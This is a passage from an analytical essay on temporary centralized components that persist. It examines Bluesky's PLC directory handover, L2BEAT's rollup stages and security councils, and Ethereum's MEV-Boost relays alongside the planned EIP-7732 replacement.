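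Bluesky has made more progress on changing the operator. Under the September 2025 plan, a Swiss association would run the directory, set its policies and rate limits (caps on how many requests one party can make), and hold the related intellectual property. The association, called the PLC Organization, formed in early 2026 with start-up money from Bluesky. Newbold is one of its five board members. Another, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, has disclosed a small investment in Bluesky. The other three have worked on security or standards at organizations such as Mozilla, Google and the web standards body W3C. The PLC Organization reports that by late September 2026 it had statutes and a bank account but had not yet written the policies that would govern the directory after the transfer.

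The association probably does not operate the directory yet. On 24 November 2026, Newbold wrote in *PLC Directory and Rate-Limits* that "we are rolling out" a change to how the directory limits requests, one of the matters Bluesky had said the association would decide. He belongs to both organizations, so "we" could mean either. But he mentioned no handover, and only eight weeks earlier the association had said it was preparing for one.

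A handover would also leave a second central component in place. Burks examined the directory's history and found two keys that Bluesky seems to attach to every account it creates. Someone who stole them could potentially redirect all those accounts to their own server. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* (2026) estimated in September that Bluesky hosted 69.5 million identities, while Blacksky, the largest independent host it named, had 42,000. It put another 43.5 million in a category that is largely spam. Users who never replace Bluesky's keys will still depend on the company after the association takes over.

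The numbers may also explain why nobody has finished a decentralized successor. Bluesky could best afford to build one but would gain the least, because it already trusts itself to run the directory. The independent hosts would gain more, but they are tiny. Some outsiders do contribute. *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) mentions that the independent project Microcosm already runs copies of the directory. The operator's self-interest is a weaker explanation, since Bluesky provides the directory for free and has paid to set up the body that is meant to take it over. Bluesky may still value control over the timing of the handover, which it has kept so far.

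### What case histories can show

Documents from the time are good evidence of what people intended. Egevang and Francis warned about the flaws of address translation before anyone had much experience with it, so nobody can attribute its long life to its inventors mistaking it for a finished solution. Kucherawy described the browser makers' lack of interest while the DBOUND group still existed, so his account is less likely to be an attempt to assign blame for the group's closure.

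Dated records also show the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. Bluesky seems to have dropped the "placeholder" story about a year before it announced the Swiss association, so the announcement is unlikely to have prompted the change. The records reveal less about motives. Newbold may have wanted to reassure users, to attract other applications, or to describe a system that had become too hard to replace, and the heading of his edit is consistent with all three.

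Causes are even harder to establish, because nobody can observe how the internet would have developed from the 1990s without address translation. A worse address shortage might have pushed operators to adopt IPv6 sooner, or it might have kept many people offline for longer. The only available comparison is between networks that faced different costs, such as Reliance Jio and older operators, but those networks also differed in many other ways.

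Case histories cannot show how often stopgaps become permanent. If internet engineers had launched 1,000 stopgaps, a writer could find three stories like these whether the engineers had removed 990 of them on schedule or only ten. Writers also tend to pick famous survivors, and a counterexample such as the end of US government stewardship of internet names shows only that removal is possible. Estimating how often stopgaps last would require a list that someone had drawn up without knowing how each one turned out.

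## Rollups: emergency councils and single sequencers

Rollups come close to providing such a list. Since June 2023, L2BEAT has rated them against one published set of tests, whether or not they kept their promises. Most rollups launched with two centralized parts: a group of keyholders who can overrule the code, and a sequencer, the party that decides the order of transactions. The ratings cover the keyholders in detail but barely cover the sequencer. Rollups therefore also allow a rough comparison between a temporary component that outsiders rate and one that they mostly don't.

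### Three stages for removing the training wheels

Vitalik Buterin called the keyholders "training wheels" in *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*. He wanted users to see how far they were trusting people and how far they were trusting code. He also hoped to motivate the teams, since users notice a better interface more readily than a safer trust arrangement. His stages are exit conditions that consist of tests and have no dates:

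- Stage 0, full training wheels: the keyholders may decide every result themselves. The rollup must still put its transactions on Ethereum, so that anyone can recompute the results and spot a false one.
- Stage 1, limited training wheels: a proof system, the code that rejects false results, decides what Ethereum accepts. A security council can overrule it, but only if at least six of eight members agree. Enough members to block a decision must come from outside the organization that runs the rollup.
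- Stage 2, no training wheels: unless the code has a bug, nobody can overrule it, even unanimously.

A Stage 2 rollup can still have a council. Buterin would let the council step in if two independently written proof systems disagreed, or if one system accepted two different results for the same transactions. In either case everyone can see there is a bug, and the council only has to decide which result stands.

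In the discussion below the proposal, a member of the L2BEAT team put Fuel v1 at Stage 2, Arbitrum at Stage 1, and Optimism at Stage 0 because it had no proof system.

L2BEAT turned the idea into stricter tests. The main ones now in force come from L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* and a change L2BEAT made in April 2026. "Optimistic" rollups let a result stand unless somebody proves it wrong.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
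|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the proof system | A council of at least eight, with 75 percent agreeing | A council, but only for errors detected on the blockchain |
| Who can challenge a false result | A restricted group will do, if it includes council members | Anyone |
| Notice before an unwanted upgrade | 7 days, unless the council makes the upgrade | 30 days, except to fix a bug detected on the blockchain |
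| Minimum time to challenge a result on an optimistic rollup | 5 days | 7 days |

In *Keynote*, L2BEAT's founder, Kiepuszewski (2024), explained why the proof system and the 75 percent threshold should be used together. Suppose a rollup has eight council members and no proof system. A thief who controls the posting of results could post a false one and pay three members to do nothing, leaving five votes, one short of the six needed to reverse it. If a proof system rejects the false result, the thief instead needs six members to sign it. A member offered $10 million to do nothing can avoid voting by losing a key or taking a long flight, but persuading six people from different companies and countries to sign a theft is much harder.

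Council members at Stage 1 can still upgrade the code without notice, so they can replace the proof system that normally limits them.

### How many rollups have reached each stage

On 30 April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* listed five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Starknet and Scroll, which attach a mathematical proof to each result, also had the rating in late 2025, so the total was probably about seven. In May 2026, Seidl wrote in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* that "very few" networks had reached Stage 2. Most of the others were at Stage 0.

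The picture is quite different by value. These are the holdings of the five optimistic rollups, from L2BEAT's *Value Secured* for the three largest and L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) for the other two:

| Rollup | Value held | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | $15.63 billion | 30 March 2026 |
| Base | $10.74 billion | 30 March 2026 |
| OP Mainnet | $1.46 billion | 30 March 2026 |
| Ink | $0.41 billion | 1 May 2026 |
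| Unichain | $0.14 billion | 1 May 2026 |
| All rollups | $31.16 billion | 30 March 2026 |

Most rollups had not reached Stage 1, but most of the money in rollups was in ones that had, because the three largest held 89 percent of it. This fits the idea that a successor gets finished when one party gains enough from it to pay the whole cost. Only a large rollup can spread the cost of a proof system over billions of dollars in deposits.

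Some of this money has less protection than the rating suggests. About half of Arbitrum One's total was in tokens that arrived through outside bridges, and the owners of those tokens also have to trust the people running the bridges. The totals can change quickly, and by 3 August 2026 Arbitrum One held $9.72 billion, according to L2BEAT. A further $7.9 billion was in networks that L2BEAT listed in April as "others", a category Kiepuszewski had proposed for systems whose only real protection is a group of keyholders.

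*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 of the projects that L2BEAT tracks, including many that are not rollups by L2BEAT's strict definition. In about 86 percent, somebody could change the code instantly, before users had time to leave. In about half, the party that posts results to Ethereum could freeze withdrawals. The risks within the 86 percent vary greatly, since it includes both projects where only a large, independent council can make an instant change and projects where a few employees can.

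### Changes to the tests

A rollup can lose its rating without changing anything, because L2BEAT revises its tests. In December 2023, L2BEAT tightened its requirements for councils. The following May, a proposal sought to restructure Arbitrum's council so that Arbitrum would keep its Stage 1 designation and "not fall back" to Stage 0. According to Arbitrum's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), token holders cast 188.6 million votes for the change and about 77,000 against.

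OP Mainnet had a harder time. It opened its proof system to everyone in June 2024 and earned Stage 1. That August a bug appeared, and the rollup fell back on a mode in which only the Optimism Foundation could post or challenge results. In January 2025, L2BEAT's *Stages update* pointed out how a dishonest foundation could use this safety measure to rob its users:

1. The foundation switches on the fallback mode.
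2. It bribes four of the 13 council members to do nothing. Only nine are left, and ten must agree to intervene.
3. It posts a false result and waits seven days.
4. It withdraws everybody's money.

L2BEAT therefore adopted a more general rule for Stage 1. Bugs aside, nobody should be able to block a withdrawal indefinitely, or push through a false one, without compromising at least 75 percent of the council. OP Mainnet and another large rollup, ZKsync Era, did not meet the rule. L2BEAT gave projects six months to adapt, and the rule took effect at the end of July 2025. Buterin then congratulated Base, Optimism, Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto on meeting the new standard, as davewardonline reported. Base had set up its council only that April, according to Base's *Security Council*.

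A deadline backed by a public downgrade seems to have worked here. Less than a year earlier, Kiepuszewski had complained that teams had used training wheels "for too long" and that most of the networks he tracked had no proof system. Some of the six may have been planning the work anyway. But Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* adopts L2BEAT's definition as part of its technical specification, which suggests the rating influenced the design.

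In April 2026, L2BEAT also loosened its Stage 1 requirements for optimistic rollups, cutting the minimum challenge period from seven days to five. The seven-day period was meant to cover an attack in which most of Ethereum's validators conspire to suppress a challenge. It gave everyone else six days to organize a breakaway network and one day to submit the challenge there. L2BEAT decided that this was excessive for Stage 1, where users already trust a council that can replace the code immediately. The new minimum allows one day to defeat an attacker who bribes validators to leave a challenge out and four days to recover from network failures. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* records a cut to five days on its ordinary withdrawal route.

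Arbitrum One was already below the old minimum. Its window was six days and eight hours because its settings assumed that Ethereum added a block every 13 seconds. Ethereum's switch to staking shortened the interval to 12, so the window shrank although nobody had edited the rule, a small but clear case of drift. Arbitrum's developers left a planned fix out of an upgrade, and L2BEAT let the rollup keep its rating while discussing a lower minimum. The technical argument for five days is reasonable, but the exception went to the rollup that held the most money.

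In late 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* also reported an unwelcome side effect of the tests: some projects were increasingly using their councils to pass and losing interest in strengthening their proof systems. On Starknet, one operator normally posts the results, but if it stops or censors somebody, any three of the 12 council members can post them instead. Starknet passes because users would be stuck only if at least ten members refused. But posting a result requires a lot of computing equipment, and L2BEAT doubted that the council could do it quickly. Nobody had specified how a censored user would contact the members, either. A team can move up a stage by giving its temporary council another job, which makes the council harder to remove later.

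L2BEAT proposed that Stage 1 protections should hold even if the council never acted again. Starknet and Scroll did not meet this requirement at the time. A reply on Starknet's forum, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, argued that the requirement belonged in Stage 2. It also suggested moving the existing requirements for Stage 2, then the final stage, to a new Stage 3.

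### Single sequencers

No stage requires a rollup to have more than one sequencer. Kiepuszewski said in 2024 that decentralizing the sequencer was not "super important for the security of user funds". A sequencer can delay a transaction or put another ahead of it, but on a rollup with a good proof system it cannot steal a deposit. Users can also withdraw without the sequencer's help. They could still do so when the operator of the trading network dYdX stopped posting results for its rollup.

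A single sequencer can do other kinds of harm. If it breaks down, the network stops processing transactions. Its operator also sees orders before anybody else, so they could buy a token just before a large purchase pushes up the price. Leaving the network does little to help someone with an urgent transaction, such as a borrower who has seconds to save their collateral. Ishmaev and colleagues collected incidents from 2022 to 2025 and found that they were concentrated in sequencer outages and failures to include transactions.

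Most rollups still have one sequencer, according to the same study. DL News' *Ethereum layer 2 rethink?* reported in February 2026 that Offchain Labs controlled Arbitrum's sequencer and the exchange Coinbase controlled Base's. Those two rollups held about 85 percent of the money in all rollups the next month. By contrast, Kevin Liu, a co-founder of the network Metis, described a plan to share sequencing revenue among operators who put up a stake.

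Teams have thus made more progress on the components that affect their rating, councils and proof systems, than on their sequencers. The ratings may be one reason, but sequencers also differ in other ways. A single sequencer gives users almost instant confirmation, and removing it protects deposits less than improving a council or proof system does. It can also be profitable. Arbitrum, for example, auctions priority in its transaction order, and in April 2026 Offchain Labs adjusted the minimum price, partly to steady the income of the organization of token holders that governs the network. The difference in progress is consistent with operators keeping components that earn money, but this comparison cannot separate that motive from the effect of the ratings.

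### Why teams keep control

On 3 February 2026, Buterin wrote that progress toward Stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected", ForkLog reported. Ethereum itself was also handling more transactions at lower cost, so it needed rollups less. He concluded that people should stop thinking of rollups as extensions of Ethereum with the same guarantees. In his view, they form a spectrum, and some will always depend more on their operators. He still wanted any network that handles ether to reach at least Stage 1.

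Two weeks later, Rudolf (2026) wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation in *Announcing the Platform Team at EF* that the early model of rollups had given way to a network of differentiated rollups. The two statements don't cancel any team's promise, but they make it easier for a team to describe its control as a permanent feature.

Teams have several reasons for keeping control. Asked why more of them did not work toward Stage 1, Kiepuszewski listed "complexity, time, cost, talent". He added that specialist providers now launch most rollups for other companies, so the company whose name is on a network often did not build it. Seidl, whose data company has received grants from Optimism, defends the slow pace as sensible caution, because a bug in a proof system could make users lose everything. Difficulty does not fully explain the delay, though. By Kiepuszewski's account, dYdX had built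 a rollup four years earlier that fell short of Stage 2 only because of how it made upgrades, although its simpler, single-purpose design probably made this easier.

Some projects may also never go beyond Stage 1 because regulators require them to retain control, as Buterin acknowledged. Customers can want this too. In April 2026, ZKsync's token holders cut its council from 12 signers to eight, the smallest size L2BEAT accepts, and moved toward a membership made up only of organizations. According to L2BEAT, this reflected the preferences of banks and other institutions building on ZKsync's technology.

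The law can also give teams a reason to give up control. Kiepuszewski recalled that a British court had ordered the keyholders of a protocol called Oasis to extract funds from it, which they could do only because their keys gave them that power. He thought a Stage 2 rollup might have legal advantages because it has no intermediary who could take users' money. Whether regulation prolongs a council therefore depends on what regulators ask for, and a team that cites regulation as a reason to keep its council should be able to name the rule.

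Councils have also used their powers for new purposes. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council consulted law enforcement and then froze 30,766 ether linked to a theft from another project, KelpDAO. Buterin had justified the override at Stage 1 as a remedy for bugs in the proof system, but no such bug caused this theft. Many users probably welcomed the freeze. Even a perfect proof system would not have frozen the money, so better code no longer removes every reason to have the council.

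The councils now have many of the features of permanent bodies. Sixteen candidates applied for six seats on Arbitrum's in the spring of 2026, and ZKsync pays its members $3,000 a month. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* advised letting the council, which guards more than $14 billion, keep its emergency powers, and rejected limiting it to a veto. This resembles the process Pierson described, in which an institution becomes harder to abolish as people adapt to it, though it could also simply mean that the council is useful.

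Buterin has proposed that Ethereum include a built-in function for checking rollups' proofs. If that function had a bug, Ethereum's developers would fix it in a network-wide upgrade, so individual rollups would have less need for their own emergency councils.

### When a council makes a rollup safer

Buterin's May 2025 model, the source of the earlier sample results, also shows how good the code should be before a team moves up each stage. In the model, each council member has an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, so the chance that exactly k of n members are broken is C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n.

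At Stage 0, the rollup fails if at least four of seven members are broken. The probability that exactly four are broken is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.2552 percent, where 35 is the number of ways to choose four members. Five broken members add 0.0170 percent, and six or seven add 0.0006 percent, for a total of 0.2728 percent.

At Stage 1, there is a 3.809 percent chance that three or more of the council's eight members are broken, which is too many for the council to correct a failed proof system. There is a 0.0023 percent chance that at least six are broken, which is enough to force through a false result. If the proof system fails with probability p, the rollup therefore fails with a probability of about 0.03809p + 0.0000234. At Stage 2, with a single proof system, the rollup fails with probability p.

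To find the best moment to move up a stage, set the two chances equal:

- Stage 1 against Stage 0: 0.03809p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728, so p = 7.1 percent.
- Stage 2 against Stage 1: p = 0.03809p + 0.0000234, so p = 0.0024 percent, the 1 in 41,000 given earlier.

Stage 1 is safest for every value of p between those two figures, and the upper figure is about 2,900 times the lower. Buterin was especially wary of rushing to Stage 2 if it took engineers away from strengthening the proof system. He was less sympathetic to teams that stay at Stage 0 because six signatures might take too long to collect in an emergency. He suggested that they could let any one council member delay withdrawals for a week or two to give the others time to act.

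Proof systems do have bugs, such as the one at OP Mainnet in 2024. On 3 November 2026, Scroll received a report of a flaw in the code that checks its proofs, and it deployed a fix a week later. Scroll said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). Under Stage 2 rules, a team could not deploy a fix that quickly unless the flaw had become evident on the blockchain.

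Buterin did not calculate what happens if council members fail together, as they did at Ronin. To extend his model, suppose there is also a 1 percent chance, chosen only for illustration, that the whole council fails together, perhaps because its members collude or use the same compromised software. Stage 1 then fails with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.03809p + 0.0000234), where p is the probability that the proof system fails. Stage 2 becomes safer than Stage 1 once p falls below about 1.04 percent, which is more than 400 times the threshold in Buterin's model. The proof system therefore no longer has to be nearly perfect before the council does more harm than good. The threshold between Stage 0 and Stage 1 stays at 7.1 percent because a joint failure is equally disastrous at both stages.

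The kind of joint failure matters as much as its probability. If the 1 percent chance is that all the members become unreachable and cannot sign, the crossover between Stages 1 and 2 remains at exactly 0.0024 percent, because users still have the proof system, which is all they would have at Stage 2. The much higher figure applies only if the members might all sign a false result. Spreading members across companies and countries, as L2BEAT requires, therefore matters more as protection against joint theft than against joint absence.

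Buterin favours a design in which the council decides only when two independent proof systems disagree. Suppose each system independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, and a majority of seven council members breaks ties. The rollup fails if both systems fail, or if one fails and the council backs it. The table compares this design with the others when p is 1 percent. The last row and the last column further extend Buterin's model.

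| Arrangement | Members fail independently | With an added 1% chance of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | 0.27% | 1.27% |
| Stage 1 | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Stage 2, one proof system | 1% | 1% |
| Stage 2, two proof systems and a tie-breaking council | 0.015% | 0.035% |

The last design is the safest in both columns, because a corrupt council can do nothing while the two systems agree. The protection is weaker if the systems share code or designers, since the same mistake could then break both. Base already uses a pair of proofs for a faster withdrawal route, which takes one day instead of five. But one of the proofs relies on trusted hardware, and Kiepuszewski did not accept such proofs for Stage 2, because the manufacturer could forge them.

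### Teams that publish no estimate

All of these results depend on p, and a team that never publishes its estimate can defend almost any decision. Suppose a team privately puts p at 0.5 percent. If its council members fail independently, abolishing the override would make the rollup about 23 times more likely to fail. If there is a 1 percent chance of joint theft, abolishing it would halve the risk. In either case, the team can tell users that the code is not ready yet, and users cannot tell whether it is being careful or wants to keep control.

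A good track record would not be enough to show that p is low enough. If p is an annual probability and nothing has gone wrong in n independent years of operation, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on p at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that p is below 1.04 percent would take almost 290 years of faultless operation, or about 40 years for seven rollups running identical code. Showing that it is below 0.0024 percent would take more than 120,000 years. Teams have to rely on other evidence, such as audits and outsiders' attempts to break the code, and their estimates will partly depend on judgement.

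They could still publish those estimates, along with their assumptions about the council and the value of p at which they would give up the override. Users could then object that a figure was too high, or ask why the team had kept the override after reaching its own target. Buterin has asked sites such as L2BEAT to show audits and other signs of a proof system's maturity beside its stage. L2BEAT took a step in this direction in February 2026, when it announced in *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* that projects would have to publish the code of their proof systems and explain how to rebuild the parts that run on Ethereum. The trading network Lighter fell short because it had not published the source code of one such part. Published code lets other people make their own estimate of p, though it does not reveal the team's.

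## Relays in Ethereum block production

Ethereum itself relies on go-betweens that many of its developers once expected to remove. Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator, the proposer, to add the next block. Choosing and ordering the transactions in a block can be very profitable, just as it can for a rollup's sequencer, so specialist firms called builders compete to assemble the most profitable block and pay the proposer to use it. Builders and proposers have little reason to trust each other, so they deal through a relay, a service that both trust.

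When Ethereum switched to staking in September 2022, its rules had no mechanism for this trade. Flashbots, a group that studies the trade, provided one with MEV-Boost, a program that connects proposers to relays, according to *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?* (2023). MEV stands for "maximal extractable value", the profit available from ordering transactions. Proposers choose whether to install MEV-Boost, but people who send transactions have no say in that choice. About 90 percent of blocks came through MEV-Boost in August 2026, according to *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026), a post by Michael Neuder, who helped design the planned replacement.

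### How a block passes through a relay

Neuder divides the process into six steps:

1. Builders watch a live feed in which the relay shows the highest bid so far.
2. Each builder sends in a block, along with a bid for the slot.
3. When its turn comes, the proposer requests the best bid.
4. The relay passes that bid on but keeps the block's transactions hidden.
5. The proposer signs the bid, and the auction closes.
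6. The relay then releases the full block to the network.

A proposer that saw a builder's transactions before signing could copy the profitable ones into its own block, so the relay hides them until the proposer has signed. A builder could also promise 5 ether and pay nothing, so the relay either checks that the block contains the payment or holds a deposit from the builder.

Both guarantees depend on the relay being honest and competent. In April 2023, an attacker exploited a flaw in a relay and took more than $20 million. A relay can also refuse to pass on blocks that contain certain transactions, and some relays came under pressure to do so after Ethereum switched to staking.

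### The plan to remove relays

The 2023 case for replacing relays was that they went against Ethereum's values and cost too much to sustain, and that software outside the network's rules was fragile. Developers could make relays unnecessary, and so solve all three problems, by writing the exchange between builder and proposer into Ethereum's rules, a change known as enshrined proposer-builder separation, or ePBS.

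Relays fit the definition of a temporary central component imperfectly, because the clearest written statements that they were temporary came from researchers who wanted to replace them rather than from their operators. Flashbots came closest to being an operator that planned for its relay's removal. In *MEV-Boost Community Call #1* (March 2023), a Flashbots representative explained that it had avoided charging for its relay partly because a public good would be easier to move into the protocol than a business. This was a sensible precaution against an operator becoming attached to its revenue, but it left relays with no income.

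Some researchers soon doubted that relays would disappear. In August 2023, *Relays in a post-ePBS world* (mike, jon and colleagues, 2023) acknowledged that people had often described removing relays as the whole purpose of ePBS. Neuder and his co-authors still supported ePBS, but they predicted that relays would probably survive in a much less important role. Fenbushi Capital's *The Pursuit of Relay Incentivization* (2024) still listed "Relay is temporary" among the positions in the debate over how to fund relays.

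### Who pays for relays

On the March 2023 call, the developer Alex Stokes described relays as "a pure cost". Justin Drake, who worked on the ultra sound relay, estimated that each one cost about $100,000 a year. At that rate, ten relays would cost $5 million over five years, which was his deliberately cautious guess at how long ePBS would take. He considered that amount small for the industry and didn't think there was a funding problem.

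Relays that charged would lose builders to free ones. Max Birge of Aestus, a relay that its two founders paid for themselves, replied to Drake that every funder they asked had turned them down. Funders were afraid of influencing the market. Some builders were keen to pay relays privately, but a relay that accepted would no longer be neutral. Other participants had heard of relays giving particular builders priority access in such deals.

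Six months later, the data company Blocknative closed its relay to focus on "economically viable opportunities", according to The Block's *Blocknative suspending MEV-Boost Relay to focus on 'economically viable opportunities'* (2023). Blocknative had raised $34 million from investors, so it probably could have kept paying for the relay but saw no business reason to. That left four relay operators, none of which charged a fee, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum decentralization takes hit as Blocknative discontinues its relayer*. A proposal on the Flashbots forum would have set up a "PBS Guild" to collect donations, partly for relays. Uri Klarman, who ran the relay operator Bloxroute, preferred a fee and said validators had told him they were surprised they weren't already paying one.

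The main obstacle to funding relays seems to have been getting anyone in particular to pay, as with other public goods, rather than affordability. Builders paid proposers 40,567 ether in the first half of 2026, or about $66 million at the price of $1,635 given in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026). Ten relays at Drake's estimate would cost $500,000 over the same period, less than 1 percent of those payments.

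Neuder now thinks builders and relays will probably merge because nobody found a good way to fund relays, and that merging would make relays less neutral. Flashbots' precaution may have backfired. Relays that charged no fees did not become profitable businesses with a reason to resist replacement, but some came to depend on builders, who have their own interests.

The market was already concentrated when Blocknative left. In September 2023, MEV-Boost accounted for 93 percent of blocks over two weeks, and five entities relayed 98 percent of those, or about 91 percent of all Ethereum blocks. Neuder's 2026 post mentions "the largest three relays" but does not give their shares, so it is unclear whether concentration has increased since.

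### How EIP-7732 replaces the two guarantees

The replacement is *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to change Ethereum. It splits each block in two. The proposer publishes one part, which contains the winning bid but no transactions, and the builder publishes the transactions separately. Builders register with the network by depositing at least 1 ether.

Suppose that a builder with 20 ether on deposit bids 5 ether:

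1. The proposer includes the signed bid in its part of the block and publishes that part. Ethereum records 5 ether as a pending payment from the builder's deposit.
2. Three seconds into the 12-second slot, a large group of validators votes on the proposer's part.
3. The builder watches these votes. If there are enough, it publishes the transactions by the sixth second.
4. At the ninth second, a committee of 512 validators votes on whether the transactions arrived in time.
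5. Once the transactions are part of the chain, Ethereum transfers the 5 ether to the proposer.

The proposer also gets the 5 ether if the builder publishes nothing, as long as validators holding at least 60 percent of the stake assigned to that slot voted for the proposer's part. The builder cannot avoid paying by withdrawing its deposit, because the rules block withdrawals while a payment is pending. These rules replace the relay's guarantee of payment.

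The builder is protected from theft because it reveals its transactions only after the network accepts the proposer's part of the block. By then, no other set of transactions can fill the slot, because the signed bid contains a fingerprint of the builder's set. If the proposer publishes too late to attract enough votes, the builder can keep its transactions secret and owes nothing. However, a coalition that controlled consecutive blocks and more than 20 percent of all stake could push out a builder's block and still make the builder pay.

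The design also creates a new problem, because a builder has a few seconds between winning the auction and publishing. If market prices move against it in that time, it may prefer to publish nothing and leave the slot empty. Neuder finds this "extremely concerning", because the temptation is greatest when markets are most volatile and users most need the network.

Under EIP-7732, builders can pay from their deposits or, if the proposer is willing to trust them, promise to pay by an ordinary transfer, as they do now. The second option gives relays a way to continue.

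### The upgrade's schedule

As of early December 2026, EIP-7732 was not yet in use on Ethereum's main network. It is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which developers had planned for the first half of 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum Developers Plan 'Glamsterdam' and 'Hegota' Upgrades for 2026* (2025). In April, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) described the new exchange as "trickier than anticipated" to build.

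Developers activated the upgrade on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October. On 22 October they postponed its activation on a second test network, Hoodi, which had been planned for 26 October, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). On 26 November they rescheduled it for 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). They have not set a date for the main network. The previous upgrade reached the main network about five weeks after Hoodi. A similar gap would put Glamsterdam there in late January 2027 at the earliest, still well within Drake's five years.

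The reasons for the upgrade have changed too. In 2025, when developers were choosing what to include, supporters of ePBS began to emphasize that it gives validators more time to check each block, so Ethereum can handle larger ones. Some redefined the abbreviation as "execution payload, block separation". Neuder objects that this "moved the goalposts" away from relays.

An engineer at Sigma Prime, which develops validator software, used the change of emphasis to argue for delay. The engineer wrote in Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* that MEV-Boost worked well, so replacing it was not urgent, and that Ethereum could get most of the extra capacity without the new payment system. Developers debated the payment system but kept it in December 2025, according to EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDC) Call #171* (2025).

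A working stopgap seems to have weakened the case for its successor here, much as it did with the Public Suffix List. This successor got further than the Public Suffix List's, probably partly because it offered a benefit people wanted for other reasons.

### Why relays will probably survive

Neuder's main argument concerns the capital that builders would have to keep on deposit. A builder can bid from its deposit only if the deposit covers the bid, and the value of blocks varies enormously. These are his figures for the first half of 2026:

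| Slots, ranked by value | Paid to proposers (ether) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The single most valuable | 568 | 1.4% |
| Top 0.01% | 5,595 | 13.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 10,337 | 25.5% |
| Top 1% | 16,563 | 40.8% |
| Top 10% | 26,136 | 64.4% |
| All | 40,567 | 100% |

The average slot paid about 0.03 ether. To compete for every slot from its deposit, a builder would have needed to keep almost 20,000 times that amount idle. With a smaller deposit, it would have had to skip the most valuable auctions or add funds in a hurry.

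The cost of idle capital may not be decisive for a large builder, however. If ether could earn, for illustration, 3 percent a year elsewhere, keeping 568 ether on deposit would cost 17 ether a year, or about $28,000. Builders could easily lose more by paying for nothing, because a payment from the deposit can go through even if the builder's transactions arrive too late to count. If that had happened with 1 percent of payments by value in the first half of 2026, builders would have lost about 400 ether in total. Builders also like to cancel bids when prices move on other exchanges, and the new system, unlike relays, does not let them.

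Decentralized Thoughts (2025) warned that the deposit requirement would exclude some small builders for lack of capital. A relay can pass on their bids without a deposit.

Proposers also have reasons to stay with relays. Their software already contains relay addresses, and they have been paid through relays for years. They want the largest payment available, so if the largest bids come with a promise instead of a deposit, they will have to accept promises. Neuder expects them to deal with a few established builders and relays, which would make it harder for new builders to enter the market.

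A relay also spares builders and proposers from having to connect to each other individually. With 20 builders and 1,000 proposers, direct connections would require 20,000 links, whereas a single relay needs 1,020. Under the new rules, a relay can register as a builder and pass on the best bid it receives. Titan, a large builder, has said it doesn't plan to let proposers connect to it directly. Its representative wrote in the discussion of Lido's *Ethereum MEV Extraction and Rewards Part 2* that relays keep the auction open to all builders and publish blocks on time. He added that some validators must filter out certain transactions for regulatory reasons and need somebody they trust to do it.

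Lido, a large staking pool, had proposed to accept bids backed by a deposit from any builder, but bids backed only by a promise from builders on an approved list. A Lido contributor answered that Lido would not need to change its approach to that list much if relays remained the main route. Arthur thought this kind of adaptation usually leads to lock-in.

These are still predictions, and some come from firms that do business through relays. But Titan was describing its own plans, and if several large builders act the same way, proposers who want their blocks will have to use relays. Ethereum.org's guide to the upgrade, *Glamsterdam*, lists less reliance on relays among the benefits but adds that builders and proposers "might still choose" them.

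Neuder has also become less critical of relays. He now calls the earlier focus on relays being bad for Ethereum "a bit of a red herring", because they provide valuable services. He may be right, but his change of view shows how a component can start to look permanent to the people designing its replacement.

### What a little-used alternative can change

Relays may lose power even if they keep most of their business. *Trustless payments and relays*, a post on the Flashbots forum about joint work with Minghao Pan and 0xSybil, examines what happens when builders have another way to bid. Suppose one builder would pay up to 10 ether for a slot and its closest rival up to 6. A relay can currently attract builders by charging the winner only slightly more than the rival's bid, because bids are public and the relay can see the amount it has to beat. Under EIP-7732, the rival can send a secret bid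 straight to the proposer, so the relay can no longer see that amount.

In the model, the winning bid then almost always comes through the direct channel, so a relay cannot sustain this discount. The result depends on assumptions that real markets only roughly meet, including that all builders follow the same strategy. Still, it shows that relays would have to adjust their terms in response to an alternative, even if builders seldom used it.

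The same reasoning applies to fees. A relay could charge a builder for sparing it the deposit, the risk of paying for nothing and the work of dealing with proposers. If the fee were higher than the value of these benefits, the builder would do better to bid directly. For example, a builder that used a relay only to avoid the $28,000 cost of idle capital would not pay $100,000 for the service.

The new system also gives proposers a fallback if every relay fails. Today, they would have to build their own blocks and lose much of their income. After the upgrade, they could accept deposit-backed bids that builders broadcast to the whole network. Titan recommends that proposers keep listening for these bids in case relays go down. The bids will be slower and probably lower than those sent through relays, and they will help only if enough builders send them. A developer of Commit-Boost, a rival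 to MEV-Boost, therefore suggested that Lido forbid its operators from disabling them.

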